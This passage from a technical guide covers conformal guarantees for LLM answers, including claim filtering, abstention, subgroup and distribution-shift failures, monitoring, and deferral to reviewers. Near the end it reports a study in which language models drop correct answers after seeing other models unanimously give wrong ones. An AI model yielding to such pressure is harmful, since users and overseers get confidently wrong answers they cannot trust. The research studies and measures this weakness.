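The guarantee covers the labels on extracted claims, but the user reads a merged text and wants to know if it is true. Whether the guarantee also holds for that text depends on how the system splits the answer, what the reference contains, who judges the claims and how the system merges them.

If the splitter treats "He was born in Toronto in 1942" as one claim, removing it because the year is wrong also removes the correct city. If it splits too finely, it can produce claims like "He won it twice", which nobody can check without the rest of the text. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-Based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) therefore instruct their splitter to name the subject in every claim and avoid pronouns.

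If the reference is out of date, the system may keep claims that are no longer true. The developer may also label true claims as unsupported because the reference is incomplete, which raises the threshold. Papers also differ on which claims they accept, so "90% factual" can mean something different in each. Mohri and Hashimoto accept subjective statements and reject unverifiable ones. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) accepts only supported claims and rejects irrelevant ones, even if they are true. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) rates how well the reference supports each claim on a numerical scale and accepts claims that reach a fixed cut-off.

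Large tests usually need a language model to judge the claims. To check their judge, Chen and colleagues had OpenAI's gpt-5-nano and two graduate students label the same 200 claims from biographies. The model agreed with the students on 76.5% and 77.0% of the claims, and the students agreed with each other on 73.0%. Chen and colleagues reasonably conclude that the model does about as well as a human annotator. But the students' disagreement also shows how uncertain the labels are. This matters because the guarantee requires every remaining claim to be true. If disagreements were independent, the two students would agree on every claim in a ten-claim answer only 4% of the time.

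The proof also assumes that the merged text is true exactly when all its claims are. A language model might merge "He moved to Paris" and "He wrote two novels" into "He moved to Paris, where he wrote two novels", which adds the unsupported claim that he wrote them there. In one of Mohri and Hashimoto's examples, the filtered biography of the Indian high jumper Sharad Kumar describes him pursuing sport "despite his condition", although the filter had removed the claim about his polio. They suggest showing the separate claims next to the text so that users can check the merging. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) also warns that repairing a filtered answer with a language model can bring back fabricated claims. It proposes calibrating the sampling so that the model generates, from a high-confidence region, complete answers that need no repair.

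### Empty answers

An answer with no claims contains no false ones, so it counts as correct. Conformal factuality therefore limits the joint error rate, which here is the share of all questions whose answer contains at least one false claim. A system can meet any such limit by abstaining often enough.

Chen and colleagues propose four measures that show whether anything useful is left:

- The non-empty rate is the fraction of answers with at least one remaining claim, which is the system's coverage.
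- Non-vacuous factuality is the fraction of non-empty answers whose claims are all true, or 1 minus the selective risk.
- Sufficient correctness is the fraction of questions for which the text contains enough correct information to work out the answer.
- Conditional sufficient correctness is the same fraction among questions whose unfiltered text was already sufficient, so it measures only the damage done by the filter.

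If v is the non-empty rate and f the non-vacuous factuality, the usual measure of factuality equals

(1 − v) + v × f,

so it can rise because the answers are better or because more of them are empty. *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (2026) reports both v and f for GPT-6 Luna, a recent model, on Natural Questions. With a 95% target, 17.23% of the answers were non-empty, and every claim was supported in 89.14% of those. Without the filter, every answer was non-empty and 65.33% were fully supported. The table converts these figures into outcomes for 100 questions.

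| Outcome | No filter | Filter with a 95% target |
|---|---|---|
| Answer with every claim supported | 65 | 15 |
| Answer with an unsupported claim | 35 | 2 |
| Empty answer | 0 | 83 |

On the usual measure, the system improves from 65% to 98%. For every 100 questions, the filter prevents about 33 flawed answers but reduces the number of fully supported answers by 50. About 11% of the answers that users still receive contain an unsupported claim. This does not violate the guarantee, because a 5% limit on the joint error rate allows a selective risk of up to 5/17.23, or 29%. In the paper's tests of two models on three data sets, a higher target meant fewer non-empty answers in all six combinations, though the size of the drop varied.

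At such low coverage, claim filtering may have no advantage over withholding whole answers. A developer should compare it with a threshold on a single score for the whole answer, set to give the same coverage.

An answer can also keep some claims and still be useless. A text that says only that Lincoln was the 16th president is true, but it doesn't help someone who asked where he was born. Chen and colleagues measured sufficient correctness at a 95% target. Conditional sufficient correctness was at least as high as the unconditional figure in every model family they tested, and the gap was widest on mathematics and Natural Questions. Some of the insufficient texts were therefore already insufficient before filtering.

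### Adjusting the guarantee and improving the score

Mohri and Hashimoto use one threshold for every question and acknowledge that the error rate for a particular subject or user may be far from the target. Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, found that the error rate in biographies varied with the popularity of the person's Wikipedia page. If half the requests are about famous people, a system with an error rate of 2% on those requests and 18% on the rest still meets an overall limit of 10%.

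Their remedy is to let the threshold depend on features of the question, such as the popularity of the page. The guarantee then holds within each group the developer has specified, not just on average over all of them. In the simplest case, where the groups do not overlap, this is similar to calibrating each group separately. The method needs enough labelled answers from every group, and its guarantee does not cover groups the developer did not specify.

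A stricter threshold for difficult questions would leave more of their answers empty, so Cherian, Gibbs and Candès also let the promised probability vary. When a high probability would require removing too much of an answer, the system keeps more claims and reports a lower probability, such as 63% instead of 90%. This is more informative than an empty answer if the user sees the number and can check the claims. It is less suitable for an application that needs the same reliability every time, such as a drug-dose service, where text with a 63% chance of being free of errors may be worse than no text.

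Another technique, called boosting, is meant to keep more claims by improving the confidence score. It combines several scores and searches for the weights that leave the most claims after calibration. Filtering is heavy because some false claims score higher than many true ones, and boosting addresses this directly. As with any choice of score, the developer has to learn the weights from examples outside the calibration set.

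### Reasoning, where a step needs its premises

Filtering claims one at a time suits biographies, where claims such as a person's occupation and date of birth don't depend on each other, but most steps in a mathematical solution depend on earlier ones. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the model writes two expressions for the slope of a line and then sets them equal. A filter that scores each claim separately removed the second expression but kept "setting these equal gives". The remaining claims were all true, but the reader could not tell which expressions were being set equal.

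An answer is coherently factual if each claim follows from the claims before it, the question and accepted background knowledge. A deducibility graph represents these dependencies, with arrows from each claim to the claims that depend on it. The system removes claims that score below a threshold, then removes any claim that has lost one of its premises. Suppose step A scores 0.90, step B scores 0.40, and step C, which needs both, scores 0.80. With a threshold of 0.63, the ordinary filter keeps A and C, while the coherent filter keeps only A.

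Calibration works as before, except that the developer looks for the lowest threshold above which every filtered version of the answer is coherently factual. Rubin-Toles and colleagues also tried calibrating the ordinary filter first and removing unsupported steps afterwards. The resulting answers were coherent, but this method removed more errors than the target required, along with more true claims.

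They tested the method on GPT-4 solutions to MATH problems collected by Mohri and Hashimoto, and used GPT-4o to draw the graphs. At 90% coherent factuality, the system kept close to 80% of the claims, and at 85% it kept nearly 90%. The ordinary filter missed its target under the stricter definition. A filtered solution counted as a success if it had no errors, even if it did not solve the problem. With a 90% target, 64% of these successes contained a correct final answer, the same share as with the ordinary filter.

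A partial solution can still help the model try again. Without filtering, GPT's solutions had an error rate of 28%. Rubin-Toles and colleagues gave the filtered steps back to the model and asked it to fill in the gaps. With a 95% target, the error rate fell to 10% when the filter kept the steps coherent, but only to 26% with the ordinary filter. With an 85% target, the rates were 14% and 19%. The completed solutions have no guarantee, because the model adds new steps after the filtering.

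*Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) objects that the method requires the true logical dependencies, which may not be available. This is only partly right, because the lower bound on factuality holds for any graph as long as people judge directly whether the filtered calibration answers are coherent. A bad graph then makes the system remove more claims than necessary. But direct judgment is laborious, and Rubin-Toles and colleagues also used labels that take less work. These labels record whether each claim would be true if its premises were, and they do depend on the graph. GPT-4o had difficulty drawing graphs for long solutions, and for biographies it produced nonsensical graphs, including some in which claims depended on each other in a circle.

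### Scoring claims against retrieved documents

Chen and colleagues tested retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the model receives relevant documents along with the question. The documents make answers more accurate and let the system score each claim by whether the text supports it. On biographies of lesser-known people, the small Qwen3-4B with a reference gave sufficient answers about as often as Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1. Every question came with a document that had enough information to answer it. Real search systems sometimes return the wrong document, so the results are a best case for retrieval.

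Chen and colleagues used biographies, MATH and Natural Questions again, but with hundreds or thousands of questions. For the biographies, the reference was the person's Wikipedia page. They compared two kinds of claim score. One is a language model's answer when asked how confident it is that the claim is true. The other comes from an entailment model, a much smaller network trained to judge whether one text follows from another.

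When language models scored the claims, numerical ratings worked better than yes-or-no judgments, and averaging five ratings helped consistently. Asking the model to reason first or to highlight its evidence did not reliably help. Giving it the reference increased the share of true claims that remained after filtering. Scoring improved with model size in the Llama family, got worse in the Qwen3 family and showed no pattern in SmolLM2, a family of very small models.

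On biographies, an entailment model that compared each claim with the whole document did at least as well as the language models, but on mathematics, language-model scores kept more of the true claims. This may be because a correct step in a solution can follow from a calculation that isn't in the reference.

Chen and colleagues estimate that, for 2,000 tokens, the entailment model DeBERTa needs 4.9 × 10^11 operations and the language model gpt-oss-20b needs 1.44 × 10^13, about 29 times as many. The factor is about 67 for Qwen3-8B. Their claim that entailment models need less than a hundredth of the computation therefore holds only against DeepSeek-R1, which is much larger. Even a 29-fold reduction is substantial for a system that has to score every claim in every answer. At high targets, however, filtering with any of the scores removed most of the true claims, so reducing the computation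 does not solve the problem of empty answers.

### Mismatched calibration data and false claims that look plausible

Labelling claims is slow, so a developer may want to reuse someone else's calibration set. Chen and colleagues tested this by using Mohri and Hashimoto's hand-labelled GPT-4 answers to set thresholds for Qwen3-4B's answers. For comparison, they also set thresholds using Qwen3-4B's own answers to 50 questions.

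With the GPT-4 answers, factuality could fall below the target, especially when the target was high, and the drop was large on mathematics. Some entailment scores still met the target but kept few true claims. When Chen and colleagues switched to Llama 3.2 3B, even those scores fell short. They conclude that a developer must collect calibration answers with the same answering model and scorer as the finished system. That is sound advice, but the experiment changed several things at once, and any of them could have caused the drop. Mohri and Hashimoto's GPT-4 had answered without documents, and people had labelled its claims with the help of Google, while gpt-5-nano labelled the new answers against a reference.

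In another experiment, Chen and colleagues replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims in each test answer with false ones ("distractors"). They had gpt-5-nano write each distractor as a plausible model mistake and rewrite it until a check confirmed that the model would take it for its own output. They left the calibration answers unchanged. Factuality fell sharply as the share of distractors rose, and on mathematics it fell quickly even at 10%. An answer with ten true claims gets one false claim at 10% and five at 50%, and the filter has to remove all of them for the answer to count as correct. Very high targets recovered some of the lost factuality but removed many more true claims.

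This is a severe test because every answer contained distractors designed to be hard to detect. Chen and colleagues put them directly into the answers rather than the documents, so the experiment measures how well the filter handles false claims, not how often misleading documents would cause a model to make them.

A developer who expects distractors can add some to the calibration answers too. Chen and colleagues tried this with distractors in 25% of the test claims. With 10% in the calibration answers, factuality stayed far below the target. With 25% it reached the target, and with 50% the filter was stricter than necessary. Matching the proportions restored the guarantee, but left many more answers empty than when neither set contained distractors. The scores could not separate distractors from true claims, so a threshold high enough to exclude the distractors also excluded many true claims.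 The loss was greatest on mathematics, where a false step may differ from the correct one by a single digit. Outside an experiment, the developer has to guess the proportion, and will break the guarantee if the guess is too low or delete correct answers if it is too high.

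## When guarantees fail: subgroups, new inputs and changed settings

A certified error limit applies to an average, which can hide a group of users who get much worse answers than everyone else. At 40% coverage, the system in the 1,000-question example gave 400 answers, 10 of them wrong, and the developer could certify a selective risk of at most 5%. Suppose 360 of those answers were about history, with 4 errors (1.1%), and 40 were about drug doses, with 6 errors (15%). The certificate is still correct and the questions have not changed since calibration, but the 5% figure is far too low for a nurse who asks about a dose.

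### Why no method can guarantee every answer

The nurse wants a bound that holds for her question. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) credits Vovk (2012) and Lei and Wasserman (2014) with proving that no useful method can guarantee 95% set coverage at every input without assumptions about the data. The guarantee would have to hold even if the right answer changed abruptly at exactly this input, which the developer can't rule out if no calibration example has the same input. The system therefore has to include almost every possible answer in the prediction set. When the answer is a number, the set is a range with infinite length on average. By the same reasoning, a system choosing among four options has to include each one, however implausible, at least 95% of the time.

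Strictly, the theorem applies only to inputs that have no chance of recurring exactly. Some questions recur, and a developer could calibrate separately on "What is the capital of France?" if enough users asked it. But the wording of most questions appears nowhere in the calibration set, and for those questions the theorem's conclusion holds in practice.

A weaker aim is 95% set coverage in every group that makes up at least 10% of users. A crude way to achieve this is to require 99.5% set coverage overall. If the system failed on more than 5% of a group that size, those failures alone would exceed 0.5% of all cases. Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do much better, so the sets must be about as large as those with 99.5% set coverage. The crude method also works for selective risk, but certifying a limit of 0.5% takes about 600 accepted answers with no errors.

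The obstacle is that a guarantee for every group must cover groups nobody would think of, such as the tenth of users whose questions the model happens to get wrong. A hospital patient usually cares about similar patients. Barber and colleagues show that a guarantee is possible for a restricted class of groups, with a trade-off that depends on how complex the class is. *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control* (2025) describes other compromises, including an approximate guarantee that assumes a particular form for the distribution of the scores.

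### Calibrating each group separately

If the developer can name the groups in advance, the simplest remedy is to set a separate threshold for each. In the example, the upper bound on selective risk is about 2.5% for history and 27% for drug doses. The history threshold meets a 5% limit. For doses, the developer needs a stricter threshold or, if none meets the limit, has to make the model decline all such questions.

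The main drawback is the number of labels required. Each group now needs at least 59 accepted answers, all correct, to meet a 5% limit. To be 95% confident about five groups at once, the developer can allow each a 1% chance of failure, which raises the minimum to 90 accepted answers per group, or 450 in total. Twenty groups need 117 each, or 2,340 in total. At 40% coverage, that means labelling about 5,850 questions. The system must also recognise the group when a question arrives, which is easy for a topic but may be impossible for a user's age.

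Salem and colleagues reduce the problem of small groups by arranging groups in a tree, for example all questions, then science questions, then hard science questions. The system starts with the smallest group and answers if that group has a certified threshold and the question meets it. Otherwise it moves up to the next larger group, and it abstains if it reaches the top without answering. The thresholds for larger groups therefore apply only to questions the system didn't answer at the smaller ones. These questions tend to be harder, so Salem and colleagues calibrate the larger groups' thresholds on them.

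One study tested three small models on ARC Challenge, a set of 1,172 school science questions, with a 10% limit on selective risk. It grouped the questions as easy, medium or hard by each model's own confidence score and repeated the test on 500 random splits.

| Model | Coverage, one threshold | Coverage, tree of groups | Splits over the limit, one threshold | Splits over the limit, tree of groups |
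|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 84.9% | 47.8% | 11% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.5% | 47.5% | 9% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 29.4% | 8.4% | 9% | 3% |

The tree's selective risk was only about 2% for Qwen and Llama, so it withheld far more answers than the limit required. For Qwen, removing the correction for testing several groups raised coverage to 58.4%, and still no split exceeded the limit.

The single threshold exceeded the 10% error limit in about twice as many splits as the 5% its certificate allows. Salem and colleagues blame the small calibration sets, but an exact binomial bound already accounts for their size. The excess could instead arise because they kept the loosest of 100 thresholds without correcting for the number tested, or because an error rate measured on a few hundred test questions can exceed 10% by chance when the true risk is lower.

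Separate thresholds helped more clearly when the mix of groups changed. Salem and colleagues calibrated on equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions, then tested on a set in which half were hard. A single threshold exceeded the limit in 47% of splits for Qwen, 32% for Llama and 15% for Gemma. With one threshold per group, those rates fell to 0%, 0% and 11%. The results were similar when they defined difficulty by another model's score, so the improvement did not come only from grouping questions by the same score that sets the threshold. Plain group thresholds were enough here. The tree adds a guarantee for all groups at once and a fallback for groups with too few labels.

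### When abstention widens the gap

Making a single threshold stricter may not help the weaker group. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, tested classifiers on five datasets of photographs, X-rays or text in which a misleading clue often accompanies a particular label. For example, many patients with fluid around the lungs have a chest tube. A network that learns to rely on the tube can miss patients whose fluid has not yet been treated.

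In the MultiNLI test, a model judges whether one sentence follows from another. Lowering coverage from 100% to 50% raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next worst, so the gap between them grew from 12 points to 20. On CelebA, where the model judges hair colour in photographs of celebrities, accuracy in the worst group fell as the model abstained more.

Abstaining can raise a group's error rate when a misleading clue makes the model confident in wrong answers. Suppose a model gets 60 of a group's 100 questions wrong, and is confident in 40 of those wrong answers but in only 10 of its 40 right ones. If it declines the 50 questions it is unsure about, its error rate on the questions it answers rises from 60% to 80%. Jones and colleagues compared real classifiers with a hypothetical system that gives the same numbers of right and wrong answers overall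 but spreads them at random across groups. The real classifiers were less accurate on the worst group than the hypothetical system.

Training can reduce the problem. Jones and colleagues used a method that focuses on the group with the highest loss, which made accuracy similar across groups before any abstention. Abstaining then improved accuracy in every group. The method needs group labels during training. The sizes of the gaps may not carry over to models that write answers, because the experiments used classifiers. A developer can check for the problem by plotting a risk-coverage curve for each group.

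### New topics

Most systems also face distribution shift, which is any difference between the calibration cases and the cases that arrive later. Suppose a fifth of accepted answers in the example, where selective risk was 2.5%, now concern a new topic on which 20% of the model's confident answers are wrong. Selective risk rises to

0.8 × 2.5% + 0.2 × 20% = 6%.

It passes the certified 5% as soon as the new topic makes up a seventh of the accepted answers.

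Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) ran an early test of this problem in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*. They trained a question-answering model on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, and tested it on mixtures of SQuAD and five other datasets. The model was overconfident on unfamiliar questions, so its probabilities were a poor guide to when it should abstain. They then trained a second model to predict the first model's errors, using some unfamiliar questions as examples. The system could answer 56% of the questions at 80% accuracy with this predictor, compared with 48% using the original probabilities. The examples helped even when they came from a different source than the test questions, which is encouraging for developers who can't foresee what users will ask. The method improves the confidence score but doesn't guarantee an error rate on new topics.

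The developer needs labels from the new topic to get a new guarantee. Salem and colleagues moved from MMLU-Pro, a hard test with ten options per question, to ARC Challenge, again with a 10% limit. For Llama, 25 labelled ARC questions were too few to certify anything, 50 gave 28% coverage and 100 gave 56%. With 500, coverage reached 70%, about the same as with a full calibration set. The threshold from MMLU-Pro gave 29% coverage for Llama and none for the other two models.

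### Correcting for a shift

When a guarantee fails, a developer with few or no new labels may still be able to limit the damage or correct for it, but the requirements depend on the method.

One approach is to bound how much a shift can lower set coverage, using the total variation distance between the old and new distributions. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any one event, and it ranges from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they never overlap. "The set contains the right answer" is one such event, so with a fixed threshold, a shift of distance d can lower set coverage by at most d. If a fifth of all questions come from a topic missing from the calibration set, the distance is 0.2, and 90% set coverage can fall as low as 70%.

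*Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) extends this idea to data that drift over time. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) gives the result as

set coverage ≥ 1 − α − Σ ŵᵢ × d(Z, Zⁱ).

Here Z is the sequence of n calibration cases followed by the new one, and Zⁱ is that sequence with the new case and the i-th calibration case swapped. The developer chooses a weight between 0 and 1 for each calibration case in advance, and ŵᵢ is that weight divided by 1 plus the sum of all the weights. If the cases are exchangeable, swapping them doesn't change the sequence's distribution, so every distance is 0 and the usual guarantee holds. If older cases resemble the new one less, giving them smaller weights reduces the possible loss of coverage.

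For text, a developer can rarely calculate these distances. If a program can distinguish quiz questions from a nurse's questions by their wording alone, the distance between the two kinds of text is close to 1. The bound then guarantees nothing, even if the model answers both kinds equally well. Coverage depends on whether the nonconformity scores of the right answers have changed, but measuring this requires labelled examples of the new questions.

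Reweighting aims to restore the guarantee. It applies to covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs changes but the relation between each input and its right answer stays the same. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues introduced the conformal version in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019). When the developer computes the threshold, each calibration score counts in proportion to the likelihood ratio

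w(x) = probability of x among new questions / probability of x among calibration questions.

Suppose a calibration set has 900 general questions and 100 medical ones, but users send equal numbers of each. Weighting the calibration set to match gives each general question a weight of 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 and each medical question a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5. *Conformal Predictive Systems Under Covariate Shift* (2024) warns that weighting reduces the effective sample size and makes the coverage of prediction sets more variable. These 1,000 questions have an effective sample size of only about 360 by a common rule of thumb, (Σw)²/Σw².

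The ratio is easy to find with two known topics but harder with free text, where almost every question has its own wording. A developer can train a classifier to tell calibration questions from new ones and derive the ratio from its probabilities. If the classifier separates them almost perfectly, a few calibration questions get almost all the weight. Weighting can't help with a topic missing from the calibration set. The method also fails if the right answers change, as they can for "Who is the prime minister?" after an election.

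In *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021), Gibbs and Candès avoid having to know anything about the shift. The system changes its error level after each prediction:

α(t+1) = α(t) + γ × (α − err(t)).

The target error rate is α, and α(t) is the level the system uses for question t. The value of err(t) is 1 if the set missed the right answer and 0 if it contained it, and γ is the step size. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, a miss lowers the level by 0.009, which tends to make the next set larger, and a success raises it by 0.001. These changes cancel out at nine successes for every miss, which is 90% set coverage.

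Adding up the updates shows that, over T questions, the average error rate differs from α by the total change in the level divided by γT. The level can't move far outside 0 to 1, because at 0 the system keeps every candidate and cannot miss, while at 1 it keeps none and always misses. With these settings, the error rate over 10,000 questions must be within 1 percentage point of 10%, however the questions change. This guarantee covers only the average over time, so the system could miss most right answers for a week and make up for it later with sets that include every option.

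A larger step size γ lets the method adapt faster but makes the level fluctuate more. Gibbs and Candès acknowledge in *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) that much of the theory behind their first method assumes a fixed set of reference scores, although the developer should update them under a shift. A later version, described in *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025), runs several step sizes at once and gives more weight to those that have recently worked well.

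Both versions need to be given the correct answer after every prediction. This works for weather forecasting, where the forecaster finds out the next day whether it rained. Users of a question-answering system seldom report whether an answer was right, and many don't know. If reviewers check one answer in 100, it takes a million questions to make 10,000 updates, and the topics may have changed again by then.

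### Changing how the model runs

The guarantee can also fail when the questions stay the same but the developer changes the model's settings. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) varied two settings that companies often change, quantization and temperature. Quantization stores a model's numbers with fewer bits, which saves money or memory. Temperature controls how strongly the model's probabilities favour its first choice, and companies change it to adjust the model's style.

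One study created 12 settings by combining three levels of quantization (16, 8 and 4 bits) with four temperatures (0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2). It calibrated prediction sets for eight small models, with up to 7 billion parameters, under one setting and tested them under another. The table gives average set coverage across the models when they ran at 4 bits and a temperature of 0.5, against a target of 90%.

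| Questions | Calibrated with the same setting | Average over the 11 other settings | Worst of the 11 other settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 90.2% | 63.9% | 50.8% |
| CommonsenseQA | 91.2% | 82.7% | 78.9% |
| DBPedia-14 | 90.1% | 86.3% | 82.7% |
| MobileActions | 90.1% | 89.7% | 88.2% |

The last column averages each model's worst result. The lowest figure for any one model on MMLU-Pro was 44.3%.

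Temperature has this effect because it changes the probabilities without changing their order. For options with one-token labels, running at temperature T is equivalent to raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to add up to 1. Suppose the developer calibrated at temperature 1 and found that the system should keep options with a probability of at least 0.15.

| Temperature | Probabilities of options A, B, C and D | Prediction set |
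|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.83, 0.14, 0.02, 0.01 | A |
| 1 | 0.60, 0.25, 0.10, 0.05 | A, B |
| 2 | 0.43, 0.28, 0.17, 0.12 | A, B, C |

If B is right, the system misses it at a temperature of 0.5, even though the model itself has not changed. Selective answering has the same weakness. A system that answers only when its first choice has a probability of at least 0.8 would decline this question at a temperature of 1 and answer it at 0.5.

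Coverage generally fell most when the system ran at a low temperature, but the loss varied by model and data set. On DBPedia-14, a test of sorting texts by topic, average set coverage with mismatched settings ranged from 79.5% for one model to 94.6% for another. Doula and Mühlhäuser offer no way to predict the loss. They conclude that changing either temperature or quantization is enough to reduce coverage. However, the averages they report fix one setting only while the system is in use and include cases where both settings differed from those used in calibration, so they don't separate the two effects.

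The simplest remedy is to recalibrate whenever a setting changes. If the setting may vary without the developer knowing, the developer can calibrate under all 12 settings and use the most permissive threshold, which guarantees the target under each of them. On MMLU-Pro, the resulting sets contained 7.5 of the ten options on average, compared with 7.1 for matched calibration. The difference is small because running at a low temperature already requires a permissive threshold. At a higher temperature, the same threshold would probably keep almost every option.

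Doula and Mühlhäuser also tried inferring the likely settings from the model's probabilities for each question and protecting only against those. This method splits the permitted errors between two steps, and its sets were even larger, averaging 8.6 options. Mixing calibration data from all 12 settings gave only 68.6% set coverage, because the guarantee from mixed data applies to the average over settings rather than to the one in use.

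A new prompt can also break a guarantee. Salem and colleagues calibrated Qwen3-4B to limit selective risk to 10% with an ordinary prompt. When they then told it to reason step by step, the risk rose to 20.3%. Recalibrating with the new prompt lowered the risk to 6.7%, but coverage fell from 67% to 36%. A prompt in formal language had almost no effect, so a developer cannot tell from the wording alone whether a change is harmless. Filters for long answers can also miss their target when the calibration answers come from a different model.

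### When the model reads other answers

In some systems, a language model sees other models' answers before giving its own. Hu and Su (2026), in *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, tested what happens when those answers are all wrong. They gave four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters multiple-choice questions from ARC Challenge and TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Each model first answered alone, and Hu and Su used these answers to calibrate prediction sets for 90% coverage. Each model then saw the same question after an invented conversation in which other models all gave the same wrong answer.

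When the other models agreed on a wrong answer, set coverage fell from 90.0% to 73.9%. In one run, the conversation removed the right answer from the set for 19.8% of questions and added it for 3.2%, a net loss of 16.6 points. When the other models were all correct or disagreed with one another, set coverage rose to about 94%.

Set coverage fell more on doubtful questions than on average. Hu and Su averaged the four models' probabilities and looked at the tenth of questions whose right answers were just probable enough to stay in the set when the models answered alone. Coverage on these questions fell from 87.3% to 47.4%, while coverage over all questions was still 75.7%. Large models were not necessarily safer, since Qwen2.5-32B, the largest in the study, had an overall set coverage of 63.0% under pressure.

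Prediction sets that become wrong can also become smaller, which is dangerous if the system answers whenever a set has one member. Hu and Su looked at questions where the conversation changed the first choice from right to wrong. The set contained only the wrong answer in 12.1% of these cases for the combined models and 71.4% for Qwen2.5-32B.

Reweighting does not help, because the questions are the same and every likelihood ratio is 1. The ratios would differ if the conversation were treated as part of the input. But the developer would then have to know how often each kind of conversation occurs, and the calibration data contain no conversations. Calibrating each model separately left three of the four well below 90%, and only Gemma 2 9B stayed close.

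Calibrating on answers given after misleading conversations restored set coverage to 90.0% overall and 83.9% in the doubtful band. However, the average set grew from 2.4 to 3.1 of the four options, and the system gave a single answer to only 3.6% of questions, compared with 44.6% when the models answered alone. The developer also has to know in advance what kind of pressure to expect. Unanimous wrong answers are close to a worst case, and Hu and Su invented the conversations, so the study doesn't show how often such losses occur in real systems. They suggest that misleading documents or claims by users could have a similar effect, but they tested neither.

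### How monitoring would reveal each failure

To find a weak group, the developer needs labelled answers from that group. A random check of 200 accepted answers in the first example would include only about 20 on drug doses, with about three errors, and the overall error rate would look fine. A better check samples a fixed number of answers from each group and reports the error rates separately. The check must include confident answers, because Jones and colleagues found that the worst groups had an unusually large number of confident errors. It should also record how often the system declines each group's questions, since a group can have a low error rate simply because it gets few answers.

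New topics may be detectable before any labels arrive, because coverage falls or a classifier can easily tell this week's questions from the calibration set. But if the model is confidently wrong about the new topic, coverage and confidence scores can stay the same while selective risk rises from 2.5% to 6%. Suppose reviewers check 200 accepted answers a week and raise an alarm at 10 errors. At 6% risk, they would raise an alarm in about three weeks out of four. At 2.5%, they would raise a false alarm in about 3% of weeks, which gives about an 80% chance of at least one in a year, so an alarm should lead to a larger check rather than an immediate change of threshold. With adaptive conformal inference, a falling α(t) is also a warning that recent sets have missed too many right answers.

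Changed settings are the easiest failure to detect. The developer can store the model version, quantization, temperature and prompt with the threshold, and stop the system from using that threshold if any of them differs. When a supplier hides these details, the size of the prediction sets may reveal the change. In the MMLU-Pro test, mismatched settings reduced the average set from 7.1 options to 4.0, which a developer could see without any labels. A sudden fall in set size may look like an improvement, so it needs investigating as much as a rise. The developer can also rerun the calibration questions regularly. For multiple-choice questions, this takes only computing time because the old labels still apply, but new free-text answers need new grading.

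Misleading conversations leave the questions and the settings unchanged, so none of those checks will detect them. Hu and Su recommend a stress test before release that measures how often a model changes its answer when other models contradict it. Across two sets of experiments with six models each, this rate had rank correlations of −0.89 and −0.71 with set coverage under pressure, so models that changed their answers more often usually had lower coverage. A deployed system could also run each question again without the conversation and flag those on which the model's two answers differ. This requires an extra call, and it would also flag cases in which the other models had corrected a mistake.

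## What to do with the questions the model declines

When a system declines a question, the user still needs an answer. A nurse who gets no reply about a dose may ask a pharmacist, look it up or guess. Deferral means passing the declined question to another model or a person, here called the fallback. Abstention improves the final result only if the fallback does better on those questions than the model would have.

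### When deferring pays

Suppose a human reviewer answers every question the system declines in the 1,000-question example. The table shows the combined number of errors by the system and the reviewer if the reviewer gets 3% or 10% of those questions wrong.

| Coverage | Questions reviewed | Total errors, 3% reviewer | Total errors, 10% reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 200 | 200 |
| 80% | 200 | 86 | 100 |
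| 60% | 400 | 42 | 70 |
| 40% | 600 | 28 | 70 |
| 20% | 800 | 26 | 82 |
| 0% | 1,000 | 30 | 100 |

Lowering coverage from 60% to 40% sends 200 more questions to review. They all come from the third confidence band, where the model is wrong 10% of the time, so the reviewer with a 3% error rate removes 14 errors and the reviewer with a 10% error rate removes none. Questions in the top band should not go even to the better reviewer, because the model is wrong on only 1% of them.

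Reviews also cost money and time. Chow's rule covers this if the cost of abstaining, d, becomes s(x) + c, where s(x) is the probability that the fallback gets question x wrong and c is the cost of a review as a fraction of the cost of an error. With r(x) again the model's probability of error, the system should defer when

r(x) − s(x) > c.

*A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) gives the same condition for paid expert advice, which is worth buying when the expected reduction in loss exceeds the fee. If a review costs a twentieth as much as an error, the system should defer to the reviewer with a 3% error rate when the model's error rate is above 8%, which means 40% coverage. For the 10% reviewer, the cut-off is 15% and coverage is 60%.

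The fallback can easily be worse than the model on hard questions. When Sedoc and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to answer the science questions in GPQA Diamond and a smaller model to check the answers, the system accepted 43% of the answers, and 97.6% of those were right. About 63% of the answers it rejected were also right. The test's designers meant its questions to be hard for non-experts even with web access, so a non-expert reviewer might well get fewer than 63% of the declined questions right.

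### Learning to defer

A fixed threshold on the model's confidence doesn't account for which questions the fallback can answer well. If the model is 70% sure of its answers to a question about hospital procedure and a question about organic chemistry, the threshold defers both or neither, but a nurse may be able to correct only the first answer.

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, train a classifier to take the expert's strengths into account. Each training example includes the input, the right label and the expert's own answer. The network has one output for each label and another for "defer", and the outputs are probabilities that add up to 1. The loss on each example is

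−log p(right label) − e × log p(defer),

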